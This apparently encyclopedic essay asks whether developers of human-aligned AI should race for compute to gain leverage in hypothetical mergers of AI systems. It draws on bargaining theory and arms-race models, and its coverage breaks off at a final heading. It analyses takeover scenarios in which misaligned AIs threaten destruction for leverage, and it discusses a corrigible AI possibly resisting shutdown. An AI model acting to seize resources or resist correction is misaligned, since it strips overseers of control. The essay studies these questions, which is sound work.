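# Should developers of human-aligned AI race for resources to gain leverage in a future merger of AI systems?

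## What a merger of AI systems is, and why strength might set its terms

A merger of AI systems is a hypothetical arrangement in which two or more advanced AI systems with different goals hand their resources to one successor, which then pursues a weighted mix of those goals. Some theorists expect powerful AI systems to settle conflicts this way, because fighting is wasteful and treaties are hard to enforce. On the internet forums where the idea grew up, a merger whose weights follow each party's strength, or its chance of winning a war, is called a values handshake. None has ever taken place. (Engineers do already "merge" AI models by blending their parameters, but that technique combines skills and involves no bargain between parties.)

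If strength sets the terms of a merger, developers who want AI to serve humans seem to have a reason to gather computing power and capability early, so that human goals carry more weight in the merged system.

### From trade to merger

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the idea on the SL4 mailing list in July 2008. His post, *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they spend money on haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, some of these problems disappear, but the new firm has the ongoing expense of monitoring managers and staff who have interests of their own. Economists call this an agency cost.

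Two AIs could merge by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and giving it everything they own. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If the two functions are U₁ and U₂, the new AI maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one. Each of the original AIs would need to check the new one only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily until only one remained.

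A 2017 forum discussion, *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, describes a merger in four steps. The AIs bargain over the design of a joint successor, build it where both can monitor it, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then both shut down. The participant who proposed this argued that neither side would have to prove good faith, because they could arrange the process so that any cheating helped the other side. Another participant objected that if both AIs must shut down at the same moment, each can gain by staying on. The reply was that an AI could devise a very secure process, but this falls short of a design for one.

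Dai had left the weights open, and the essayist Scott Alexander (2018) proposed a rule for setting them in *The Hour I First Believed*. In his example, humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens build one whose goal is thumbtacks, and the two meet. War could destroy either of them. It would also use up resources, leave the winner weaker against third parties, and tempt the loser into scorched-earth tactics. If both AIs can predict who would win, there is little point in fighting to find out. So if the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of victory and both sides agree on the odds, they can replace themselves with a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander thought this better than splitting the territory, since the successor could use each resource for whatever it suits best and would face outsiders as a single power.

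Alexander published the essay on April Fools' Day as a half-serious speculation about God, but LessWrong, the forum most closely associated with these debates, uses the passage as its definition of a values handshake. The essay also suggests that strong parties might choose to give weak ones more than proportional weight as insurance, because an agent that would be generous when strong can expect generosity if it turns out to be weak. Extra strength would then gain a party less.

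Giving an AI's goal 60 percent of the weight in a merger may also not give it 60 percent of the resources. Suppose a tonne of matter makes either a thousand paperclips or a thousand thumbtacks, and each AI's utility is simply its count. A successor that maximises 0.6 times the paperclips plus 0.4 times the thumbtacks will make only paperclips, because a tonne of matter adds 600 to its score as paperclips and 400 as thumbtacks. The parties could instead write the desired split into the goal, or draw lots at 60-40 odds. Diminishing returns can also solve the problem. If each utility grows with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce exactly a 60-40 split. What matters for humans is the share, meaning the fraction of future resources that a merger devotes to human goals.

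Fixed weights can also rule out a policy that both parties prefer when they disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 27, so both prefer the second policy. No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake can carry out that policy. Critch and Russell prove more generally that the best joint agent shifts weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the agent observes. A strong party that negotiated a large weight could therefore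 lose much of it if its beliefs predicted worse than the other party's.

### What bargaining theory says about strength

Economists describe a negotiation by the agreements the parties could reach and by what each party gets if talks fail, which is called the disagreement point. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the tariff that the candidate will charge on EU goods. If they don't reach a deal, the old tariff stays and the country does not join.

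The best-known prediction of where such talks end is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It picks the agreement that makes the product of the parties' gains, each measured from the disagreement point, as large as possible. Nash showed that no other rule meets four conditions at once:

- the deal leaves no way to make one party better off without hurting the other;
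- parties in identical positions do equally well;
- the units in which anyone measures utility make no difference;
- if some options disappear and the chosen deal is still available, it remains the choice.

Under this rule, strength affects the terms only through the disagreement point, which is the outcome if talks break down. For AI systems, that might be war, sabotage or a costly standoff. The economists Esteban and Sakovics describe the general case as the outcome of some presumably wasteful interaction. A party that would do well in that interaction can refuse poor offers. Leverage is whatever improves a party's terms, which here means chiefly compute (computing power), capability, and the power to withstand or win a conflict.

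The terms of a merger can depend on each side's aversion to risk as well as its strength. In one version of the tariff example, with tariffs on a scale from zero to one, the parties settle at one half. If the candidate country is more averse to risk, the Nash solution drops to one third, which favours the EU, although neither side has become stronger. A human-aligned side that is very afraid of losing everything could likewise get poor terms despite being strong.

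*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an alternative to Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which starts from different conditions and equalises the ratios of the parties' maximal gains. It also explains that maximising the sum of utilities does not usually count as a bargaining solution, because it can leave one party worse off than having no deal. So using a weighted sum in a merged AI does not determine what the weights should be. The parties have to bargain over those first, and two capable AIs with different ideas of a fair rule could fail to agree.

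A large enough lead makes bargaining unnecessary. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines that term as strategic superiority great enough for complete world domination, and notes that this may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy. The difference matters for mergers because an AI too weak to dominate may still be able to destroy a great deal. A participant in the 2017 discussion argued that if the paperclip AI could destroy half of what the other side values, the merged AI would make more paperclips.

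### The developer, its AI and humanity

Saying that "our AI" will bargain for "us" conflates three parties: the developer, which is the company or state that owns the hardware; the AI, which may not pursue what the developer intended; and humanity, whose interests the developer may not care about.

Alignment is the match between an AI's goals and those of the people it is supposed to serve. Critch and Russell call the problem very difficult even for a single person, or a group in close agreement. If it goes unsolved, a developer can own most of the world's compute and still have an AI that bargains for goals other than those people's. If the developer solves it only for itself, whatever share the AI wins in the merger goes to the developer. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises this second worry about a single dominant system, whose absolute power would be a great temptation to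 abuse. "The human-aligned side" is therefore best read as developers who intend to serve human interests and the AI they build for that purpose, whether or not the AI does so.

Alignment work may even weaken a party's bargaining position. In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considered AIs that are corrigible, which means that they let people shut them down or change how they work. Such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or not corrigible in the same way. If AIs that can merge outcompete those that cannot, the safest systems might be left out. Dai also warned in the post that property law may not protect humans once AIs are far more capable. AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they lack that reason to preserve the laws that humans rely on.

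### Doubts that mergers will happen

The proposal assumes AIs have utility functions to combine, but present systems are neural networks with no explicit ones, and any preferences they have are encoded somewhere in billions of parameters. Researchers reported in 2025 that the choices of large language models nonetheless fit a consistent utility function, and do so more consistently in larger models. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this more strictly in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model should never pick a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one. This held for GPT-5.4 in 41.3 percent of cases with reasoning off and 58.6 percent with it on, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74.3 percent with reasoning. The test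 is severe because one small dip counts as a failure, but coherence did not increase with model size as the earlier work had suggested.

Even an AI system that ranks outcomes consistently may not pursue the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions that predicted about 94 percent of new choices across seven models. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. AI judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply telling the models to try hard produced the better piece in 76.8 percent of comparisons. Systems like these express preferences when asked, but at least in writing tasks they show little sign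 of wanting anything enough to bargain for it.

In reply to the general objection, Dai argues that AIs don't need explicit utility functions to merge. They could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between their own. That would leave merger possible for future systems, though the weights would be harder to state and check. Dai also expects self-improving AIs to end up with stable, explicit values, because these protect against manipulation and make coordination easier. Dai acknowledges that an AI with simple values, such as a paperclip maximiser, would find all this easier than one with the full range of human concerns.

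The AIs would also need a way to verify each other's code. An AI can show a rival some source code, but the rival cannot easily confirm that this is the code actually running, and it can learn little about a neural network's behaviour from reading the code. Sceptics compare this to humans building trust by looking at one another's brain scans. Small tournaments between programs that can read each other's code give a hint of what happens under pressure. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast episode, a participant in one tournament recalls that many entries simply searched the opponent's text for a string that meant "I will cooperate", which is easy to check but also easy to fake. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) imagines a far more advanced version of the problem, in a coalition where every gain in one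 member's intelligence makes the others fear betrayal, so members spend much of their new resources on appearing trustworthy, whether or not they are. Joint construction under inspection avoids some of this because both parties watch the successor from the start, but neither can see what the other has kept back.

Hidden strength would give AIs a reason to fight rather than merge. A participant in the 2017 discussion cited the political scientist James Fearon, who traced wars between rational states to two main causes. One is private information, which each side has an incentive to exaggerate or conceal. The other is the commitment problem, a party's inability to bind itself to terms it will later be strong enough to break. Defenders of mergers answer that AIs could precommit to a procedure for revealing secrets and then adjust the terms. The sceptic doubted that an AI with a valuable secret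 would agree to such a procedure, and nobody in the exchange had a model that could settle the disagreement.

Others accept that AIs will eventually coordinate better than humans but question the timing. They expect the ability to coordinate to grow gradually, and think that if humans hand over control, they will do so when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than people are. Perfect mergers would then be a problem for later, when more is known. Gradual growth does not rule out eventual mergers, but it weakens the case for racing, since compute gathered now may give little leverage by the time anyone can trade it for a share in a merged system.

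### The question

The 2017 discussion also contains the dispute that makes mergers a matter for policy. One participant objected that if an AI gets better terms by being harder to defeat, it has every incentive to make itself harder to defeat, which leads to an arms race. The reply was that nobody would need to build anything, because the parties would work out what each would have lost in an arms race and write the result into the deal. That might work for two finished superintelligences that can assess each other's prospects, but it would not obviously work for the companies and governments that build them, which act years earlier and know far less. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning (2017)* warns that, at that stage, parties that cannot agree on what a shared AI should do may each build their own, and that states in a race would have less time to make their systems safe.

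Developers who aim to serve human interests might race so that human goals receive a larger share if AI systems later merge. Racing here means gathering compute and capability faster than is prudent in order to get ahead of rivals. Whether they should race depends on how much a given lead would increase that share, how rivals would respond, and how much haste would lower the chance that the resulting AI serves humans at all. The last consideration matters because a large share won by a misaligned AI is worth nothing to humans.

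No merger of AI systems is on record, so all the evidence is indirect. Bargaining theory and mathematical models of races show what follows from stated assumptions, and are only as reliable as those assumptions. In experiments, researchers can watch people, and now AI agents, build up strength before a negotiation, but the stakes are small. Historical arms build-ups had very high stakes, but the parties were states, which could neither inspect one another's intentions directly nor merge into a joint successor. Written scenarios of deals between AIs can expose a hidden assumption but can't show whether it is true. Researchers can directly observe how AI developers and governments behave today, and this evidence is most relevant to whether rivals would match a build-up.

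## The argument for racing: how resources become a share of the future

The case for racing rests on five premises:

1. Powerful AI systems with different goals will settle their conflicts by merging, or by some similar bargain.
2. What each side could expect from a conflict will set the terms.
3. Extra compute and capability will help the human-aligned side about as much as they would help a rival.
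4. A larger share for human goals will make the future much better by human standards.
5. Hurrying will not cancel the gain, either by provoking rivals to build up too or by producing an AI that fails to serve humans.

If all five premises hold, developers who intend to serve humans should gather resources early. The doubts about mergers described above apply to premise 1, and premise 5 depends on how rivals behave and how hard alignment is. For premises 2 to 4, simple mathematics shows how much a given lead would be worth.

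### From winning chance to share

Suppose the human-aligned side and one rival bargain over all future resources, which total 1. If talks fail, they fight. The human-aligned side wins with probability p, the conflict destroys a fraction c of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. Suppose also that both sides have linear values, meaning they value twice the resources twice as much.

From fighting, the human-aligned side can expect p(1 − c) and the rival (1 − p)(1 − c). These add up to 1 − c, so an agreement saves c. The Nash solution is the share s that maximises the product of the two gains:

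[s − p(1 − c)] × [(1 − s) − (1 − p)(1 − c)]

The two gains always add up to c, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So each side gets what it could expect from fighting, plus half of what the fighting would have destroyed:

s = p(1 − c) + c/2 = 1/2 + (2p − 1)(1 − c)/2

Suppose the human-aligned side has a 30 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of everything. Its share is 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34. If racing raises its chance of winning to 40 percent, its share rises to 0.42, a gain of eight percentage points from a ten-point increase in its chance of winning. In general, an increase in the chance of winning, p, raises the share by only (1 − c) times as much, where c is the fraction the war would destroy.

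| | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| p = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Alexander's 60-40 rule is the case where c is zero, meaning that war would destroy nothing. Two sides with linear values then gain nothing by avoiding war, so they need some other reason to merge. As c grows, they have more reason to merge, and their relative strength matters less to the terms. This is a problem for the argument for racing, because extra resources improve a side's terms most when the two sides have the least to gain from merging.

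The table also shows that the weaker side can get better terms by making war more destructive. At p = 0.3, raising destructiveness from c = 0.2 to c = 0.8 adds twelve points to its share, while racing to p = 0.4 adds eight. A misaligned AI could use this kind of leverage more freely than developers who care about the people a war would kill.

The formula does not depend much on Nash's particular rule. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares three rules for dividing land between two parties who could fight over it instead, with each one's chance of winning set by the guns they hold. One rule equalises what each party gains over fighting, another equalises what each gives up from the best deal it could hope for, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule falls in between. With linear values, all three give the same share as Nash's, because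 whatever one side gives up is worth exactly as much to the other. In the model, though, extra land is worth less the more a party already has, so the rules give different shares. Guns have the most influence under the rule that equalises gains over fighting and the least under the rule that equalises sacrifices. If AI systems settled on a convention that gave little weight to threats, a lead would secure a smaller share than the formula suggests.

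### Whether resources help humans as much as they help a rival

The formula takes p as given, but racing makes sense only if the human-aligned side can use compute to increase p. An AI that serves humans may be worse at this than one that does not.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out the optimistic view that, whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence, which they could later use for many purposes. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that was available to the opponent. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one that serves humans would both begin by acquiring energy, computers and security, and would differ only in what they finally did with them.

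Christiano's assumption builds on a mathematical argument in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, each player chooses an action, and rules that treat all players alike then divide a fixed total among them. Suppose one coalition has 99 percent of the players and its opponent has 1 percent. If the large coalition knows the opponent's strategy, it can split into 99 groups of the opponent's size and have each group play that strategy independently. By symmetry, each group expects as much as the opponent does, so the opponent can expect at most 1 percent of the total. Ninety-nine percent of the resources should therefore yield at least 99 percent of the influence.

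The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with two thirds of the players can secure two thirds of the total, but a commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition just short of two thirds cannot get more than half. A minority has no guarantee. In Taylor's example, everyone picks a number and those who chose the most popular one divide the whole prize. A majority can agree on a random number and all pick it. With a thousand numbers, an outsider has a one in a thousand chance of matching it, so the majority takes nearly everything.

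For developers with less than half of the world's AI resources, this looks like a reason to race for a majority, although several human-aligned developers could reach one by joining forces instead of outbuilding one another, since Taylor's coalitions are made up of many players. The theorem also assumes that a coalition can copy its opponent's strategy. Taylor notes that in reality the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location, and that it is unclear how to adapt one agent's strategy to another's situation.

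Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, starting with alignment itself. If developers can't direct an AI's full ability towards human purposes, an unaligned AI will be able to use ideas that they cannot. Lukas Finnveden, in a comment on Christiano's post, sorted the list into three groups. First, some goals are inherently easier to pursue, since developers can more easily build AIs and institutions for aims that are easy to check, and allies can more easily coordinate around simple ones. Second, Taylor's proof requires a fixed total, but a real rival could threaten to destroy value, or leave the work of preventing extinction to others. Third, humans want more than influence. They also want to stay alive and sane, so an AI can threaten to kill them, and they may have no equivalent threat to make.

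The philosopher Joe Carlsmith extended this list in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both could gain from an agreement. Carlsmith's harder case is an AI with "locust-like" values, which wants only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A paperclip maximiser would agree to avoid such waste because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but the locust has no other use for the galaxy and so no reason to agree. One commenter thought the danger was limited. They put about 80 percent on defenders having the advantage in space, so they estimated that ignoring locusts altogether would lose perhaps a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith was sceptical of people's confidence on this point.

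Other items on Carlsmith's list are closer to the choices developers face today. An AI with moral constraints may refuse to lie or steal when its competitor does not. An AI that does not care what its successors value can skip checking them, and one that does not stop to reflect may move faster. If so, a given amount of compute increases p less for the human-aligned side than it would for a careless rival. The human-aligned side would then need more resources to keep up, which is an argument for racing, but it would also gain less from each unit. Developers could make up the difference by dropping the constraints, but their stronger AI would then have less claim to represent anyone's interests.

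### The cost of an AI that people can correct

Corrigibility could be one of the more limiting constraints on human-aligned AI, because, as Dai suggests in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a corrigible AI might not be able to merge with one that is not. The likely obstacle is that developers who could still switch off or rewrite the merged successor could cancel the other party's share at any time, so a rival would be foolish to hand over its resources. The developers could give up this control when the systems merged, but then nobody could fix a successor that had misunderstood what humans want, and the human share would be only as good as the instructions written at the merger.

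Dai thinks corrigibility puts an AI at a disadvantage well before any merger. In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai argued that a corrigible AI defers to its users even when they are mistaken, such as when they fail to understand a subtle strategy, and so will do worse than an AI that simply optimises for what they truly want. Christiano replied that users can give such an AI broad instructions, such as to acquire influence that they control and can use later. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower requests, like scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug, and suspected that arguments about safety relied on the narrow version while arguments about competitiveness relied on the broad one.

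Christiano then explained that the AI should follow the preferences people would have on reflection. Dai pointed out that such an AI might resist a real attempt to switch it off if it judged that its users would want it to keep running on reflection. Christiano accepted that developers might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, for robustness. That seems right for systems whose judgement nobody can yet verify, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage Dai identified, since an AI that reliably stops when told to would probably bargain less well than one that pursues its users' deeper interests without interruption.

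Dai also described a trick that a rival could use to worsen a human-aligned AI's terms without changing that AI's strength. The rival finds a claim that the human-aligned AI can't check with its users and that, if true, would make the rival likely to win a war, then becomes confident that the claim is true. If the human-aligned AI imitates the rival's beliefs as well as its strategies, it comes to expect defeat and accepts a smaller share. Christiano answered that the AI would copy the rival's method for finding good strategies rather than the strategies themselves. This would help, provided the method did not include the rival's odd beliefs.

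### What a larger share is worth

If value is linear in resources, moving from 25 percent of future resources to 50 percent doubles the value of the outcome. Many people don't value resources this way. A person with a comfortable house gains less from a second one, and humanity might likewise gain less from a second galaxy.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) models two great powers competing for 10,000 units of resources. Each power values its holdings at their base-10 logarithm, so one unit is worth 0, 100 units are worth 2, and all 10,000 are worth 4. The first 1 percent of the resources therefore adds as much value as the other 99 percent. Doubling a power's share from a quarter to a half raises its value from 3.40 to 3.70, or about 9 percent.

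Suppose a failed attempt leaves humans with one unit, worth nothing on this scale. With logarithmic values, trying to go from a quarter to a half would be worth at most about an 8 percent chance of failure, because a 92 percent chance of 3.70 is worth roughly the same as a certain 3.40. With linear values, it would be worth up to a 50 percent chance. The logarithmic figures depend on Forethought's arbitrary choice of 10,000 units. If the total were a million, the same doubling would raise the value from 5.40 to 5.70, and the acceptable risk would be smaller.

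The right scale depends partly on ethics. People who mainly want humanity to survive and live well could get most of that from a small share, so they should care far more about getting some share than about enlarging it. Forethought observes that impartial moral values may be closer to linear in resources. For example, someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible could use every extra galaxy. Racing for a larger share therefore appeals most to people with ambitious views about the far future.

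### Why the more cautious side gets less

Valuing resources logarithmically also makes a party averse to risk. In Forethought's model, an even chance of 10,000 units or one unit is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so a party facing that gamble would accept any guaranteed amount above 100 instead. An opponent who knows this can offer it very little.

Suppose the two sides are equally strong and war would destroy nothing. If both have linear values, the Nash solution gives each of them half. If the human-aligned side has logarithmic values and its rival has linear ones, the human share falls to about 14 percent. Increasing the human side's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent raises its share only to about 20 percent. The human side would gain more by making defeat less bad. If humans could be sure of keeping 1 percent of resources even after losing, perhaps because they had strong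 defences, their share would be about 26 percent, even with a 50 percent chance of winning.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that greater risk aversion weakens a bargainer under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates the theorem and gives the condition behind it. At the Nash solution, moving a small amount of resources from one side to the other would raise the receiver's gain from the deal by the same percentage as it lowered the giver's. A risk-averse party gets most of what it wants from a moderate share, so more resources soon add little to its gain, and the two percentages become equal at a smaller share for that party. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) reaches the same result without Nash's axioms. In its model, each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises the risk that talks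 collapse.

Rausser and Simon also show that the theorem is fragile. Under the Nash rule, fear of breakdown and other bad outcomes weakens a bargainer. Someone who is more cautious about every gamble except those involving very bad outcomes can be the tougher negotiator. This is little comfort for humans facing a powerful AI, since the outcome they fear most is losing everything.

Caution can help a bargainer when the agreement itself is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied deals that might leave a party worse off than no agreement would. A cautious party needs better terms to accept such a deal, and the Nash solution can provide them. Mergers could well carry this risk, because the successor might have a flaw that wipes out one side's share. Martin Osborne found another exception in a model where neither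 side is sure how cautious the other is. In that model, a bargainer's greater caution can leave its opponent worse off, and a bargainer may gain by seeming more cautious than it is. So the theorem applies best when both sides trust the merger and their talks are open and well informed.

A fictional case illustrates how much an aligned AI might give up through caution. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two misaligned AIs estimate their chance of taking over the world at 10 percent. They negotiate with Elara-3, an aligned AI backed by the United States, and Elara-3 accepts 25 percent of space. If the AIs valued resources linearly, a side that would probably win a war, however destructive, would never get less than half. AI Futures Project attributes the low share to two things that more compute would not have removed: Elara-3's aversion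 to risk, which it shares with the people it represents, and its horror of the deaths a war would cause.

### Without leverage there may be no offer

The argument for racing is most persuasive when one side might not be willing to negotiate, a case not considered so far. In the share formula, a side with no chance of winning still gets c/2, because the stronger side will give up something to avoid the damage the weaker side could do. But if the weaker side can't do any damage, c is zero and it gets nothing. Forethought describes a future like this, in which one major power pulls ahead before anyone has made a deal and the losers are left with nothing.

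The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between the first powerful AI and the second. The first starts preparing an attack on its potential rivals, and the second starts preparing a defence once it has caught up. The first AI wins outright if its attack is ready before the second AI's defence. In one of their examples, catching up takes an average of 60 units of time, preparing the attack 6 and preparing the defence 3, and a single AI is almost certain to prevail. In another, the averages are 15, 30 and 3, and the chance that only one AI survives is about 0.3 percent.

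A developer that falls far behind could therefore lose everything before it can bargain. Under logarithmic values this is by far the largest loss, because the first 1 percent of resources is worth so much. The model assumes that the leading AI wants to attack as soon as it can. A leader might instead be generous to weaker parties as insurance, as Alexander suggested, but it would be reckless for humans to count on that.

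Even so, the model is a better argument for staying close to the leader than for getting as far ahead as possible. Cutting the defence time by a week protects the laggard as well as cutting its lag by a week, and may provoke less alarm. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also doubt that the weaker party needs a majority. If one AI in ten were aligned, they would rather have many AIs share power than have a single winner with a 10 percent chance of being aligned. They expect the aligned minority could protect human interests by joining coalitions, as small states do. Taylor's result means that such a minority may do well but is not guaranteed to.

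A large enough lead would give the human-aligned side everything, with no need to bargain. On Forethought's scale, going from half of all resources to the whole would add only 0.30 to an outcome already worth 3.70, although if value were linear in resources, the outcome's value would double. A rival can make the same calculation and see that a human-aligned side that is pulling ahead may soon have no reason to offer it a deal.

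## What happens when rivals build up too: models of arming before a settlement

A rival that fears being left without a deal can build up too. The share formula leaves this out, because it treats one side as raising its chance of winning while the other does not respond. Economists who study conflict model both sides' choices together. Trygve Haavelmo published the first such model in 1954, and Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas, Michelle Garfinkel and others later built a field on the same idea that people can make a living by producing things or by taking what others produce. They call whatever improves a side's odds in a fight "guns" and everything worth having for its own sake "butter". Guns can include lawyers, lobbyists and the compute a developer buys for leverage.

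### Spending half to gain nothing

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) sets out the standard model. Each side starts with the same resources and chooses how much to spend on guns. Whatever the two sides have left goes into a common pot, which they divide in proportion to their guns. If each side starts with 100 and neither buys guns, the pot holds 200 and an even split gives each side 100.

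With guns, side 1 ends up with

[g₁ / (g₁ + g₂)] × (200 − g₁ − g₂) = 200g₁ / (g₁ + g₂) − g₁

One more unit of guns therefore costs side 1 one unit and brings in 200g₂ / (g₁ + g₂)². Side 1 keeps buying until the gain falls to the cost. When both sides spend the same amount g, the gain is 50/g, which equals one when g is 50. So each side spends 50, or R/2 in general. The pot shrinks to 100, and they split it evenly, as they would have with no guns, so each side takes home 50.

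The waste grows with the number of rivals. By the same calculation, each of n equal sides spends (n − 1)/n of what it owns, so each of five developers starting with 100 would spend 80 and keep 20. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that conflict is generally less severe when individuals form groups, even though the members then fight over the spoils.

The figures depend on how sharply the odds of winning respond to guns. If the sides divide the pot in proportion to the square root of their guns, each spends a third of its resources instead of half. The standard model also rules out mutual disarmament, because a single gun against none wins everything. If the odds depended on the absolute difference in guns, one gun would hardly matter, and two unarmed sides could stay unarmed as long as small leads were not too decisive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate how the odds depend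 on guns in real conflicts, and nobody has data on conflicts between advanced AIs. The model is therefore good evidence that spending on leverage can cancel out, but poor evidence of how much anyone would spend.

### How one build-up leads to another

In this model, mirroring (a rival's matching build-up) can occur without spite or panic, because it follows from each side's best reply to the other's spending. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) gives an explicit formula for that reply. With 200 at stake, the best reply to a rival's spending of g₂ is √(200g₂) − g₂.

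Suppose the two sides have kept their spending down to 20 each, which leaves each with 80. The best reply to 20 is to spend about 43. If side 1 does this and side 2 doesn't respond, side 1 ends up with 94, a gain of 14, and side 2 with 43. But side 2's best reply to 43 is almost 50, and side 1's best reply to that is 50. Side 1 then ends up with 50, which is 30 less than it had when both sides spent 20.

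A side that expects to be outspent spends less on guns, but not much less. Its best reply peaks at 50 and then falls slowly as its rival spends more. Even if side 1 spent all of its 100 on guns, side 2 would still want to spend 41. No build-up that side 1 can afford makes side 2 give up, which counts against a developer's plan to settle the matter by getting far enough ahead. But the model doesn't support simply stopping either, since a side without guns gets nothing.

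Garfinkel and Syropoulos also consider the case where part of each side's output is secure, so the other side cannot take it. If half is secure, each side spends 25 on arming instead of 50 and ends up with 75.

### A costlier war means a cheaper peace

So far the sides have divided the pot purely by their guns. Under the Nash solution, a side's share is its chance of winning times (1 − c), plus c/2, where c is the fraction that a war would destroy. Guns then move the share only (1 − c) times as far, so they are worth less. Garfinkel and Skaperdas solve this version too, and in the notation used here each side spends

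g = R(1 − c) / (2 − c)

| Fraction a war would destroy (c) | Each side spends | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 83 |

Spending falls to R/3 when war would destroy half of everything and to R/6 when it would destroy 80 percent. Two sides that expect a Nash bargain therefore have less reason to race when war would be more destructive. The calculation treats c as fixed, though, so the table leaves out the leverage a side has if it can make war more destructive.

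Alexander's proposal, which sets each side's weight in a merger equal to its chance of winning a war, does much worse. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that under this rule each side spends 50 on arms, as much as if it expected to fight, no matter how destructive war would be. A values handshake on those terms prevents the damage of war without reducing what each side spends preparing for it.

### Rules that reward guns less

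If the rule for dividing resources affects how much parties arm, some rules are better for everyone. Anbarci and colleagues proved this for two identical parties who contest some land and farm it with their own labour. All three rules they compared give each party half the land, so incomes differ between rules only because the parties arm more under some than others. They arm most under the rule that equalises what each gains over fighting, less under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and least under the rule that equalises what each gives up from its best possible deal.

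The reason is that every gun takes a worker off the land. Under the equal-gains rule, a gun improves what its owner could get by fighting, while the lost work shrinks the surplus that both parties share. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, the lost work lowers the best outcome the owner could hope for, which weakens the owner's claim. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that diplomatic disapproval of threats, even if it looks hypocritical, may reduce spending on arms by steering negotiators towards rules like equal sacrifice.

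The proof covers only equal parties. In simulations with unequal parties, the ranking usually held, but when the differences were very large, there was sometimes no rule that both parties preferred. Humans and a powerful misaligned AI could easily be that unequal. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the analysis to parties that can also trade. It finds that when the gains from trade are large, at least one of the alternatives to Nash bargaining can keep the peace without any arming, while Nash bargaining always leads to some.

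A rule can also be unstable because it gives too little weight to strength. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, consider rules that mix a fixed even split with a split by guns. Under a pure even split, nobody has a reason to arm, so no resources are lost to arming. But one side could then buy a single gun, start a war against an unarmed opponent and take whatever survived. If war destroys less than half of the total, that side gets more than it would from an even split, so the arrangement collapses. To be stable, the rule has to give guns a weight of at least 0.2 when war would destroy 20 percent of the total, and about 0.8 when it would destroy 1 percent. Developers therefore may not be able to rely on bargaining rules that resist threats, since an AI that expected to win quickly and with little destruction would not respect a rule that gave no weight to its strength.

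### The paradox of power

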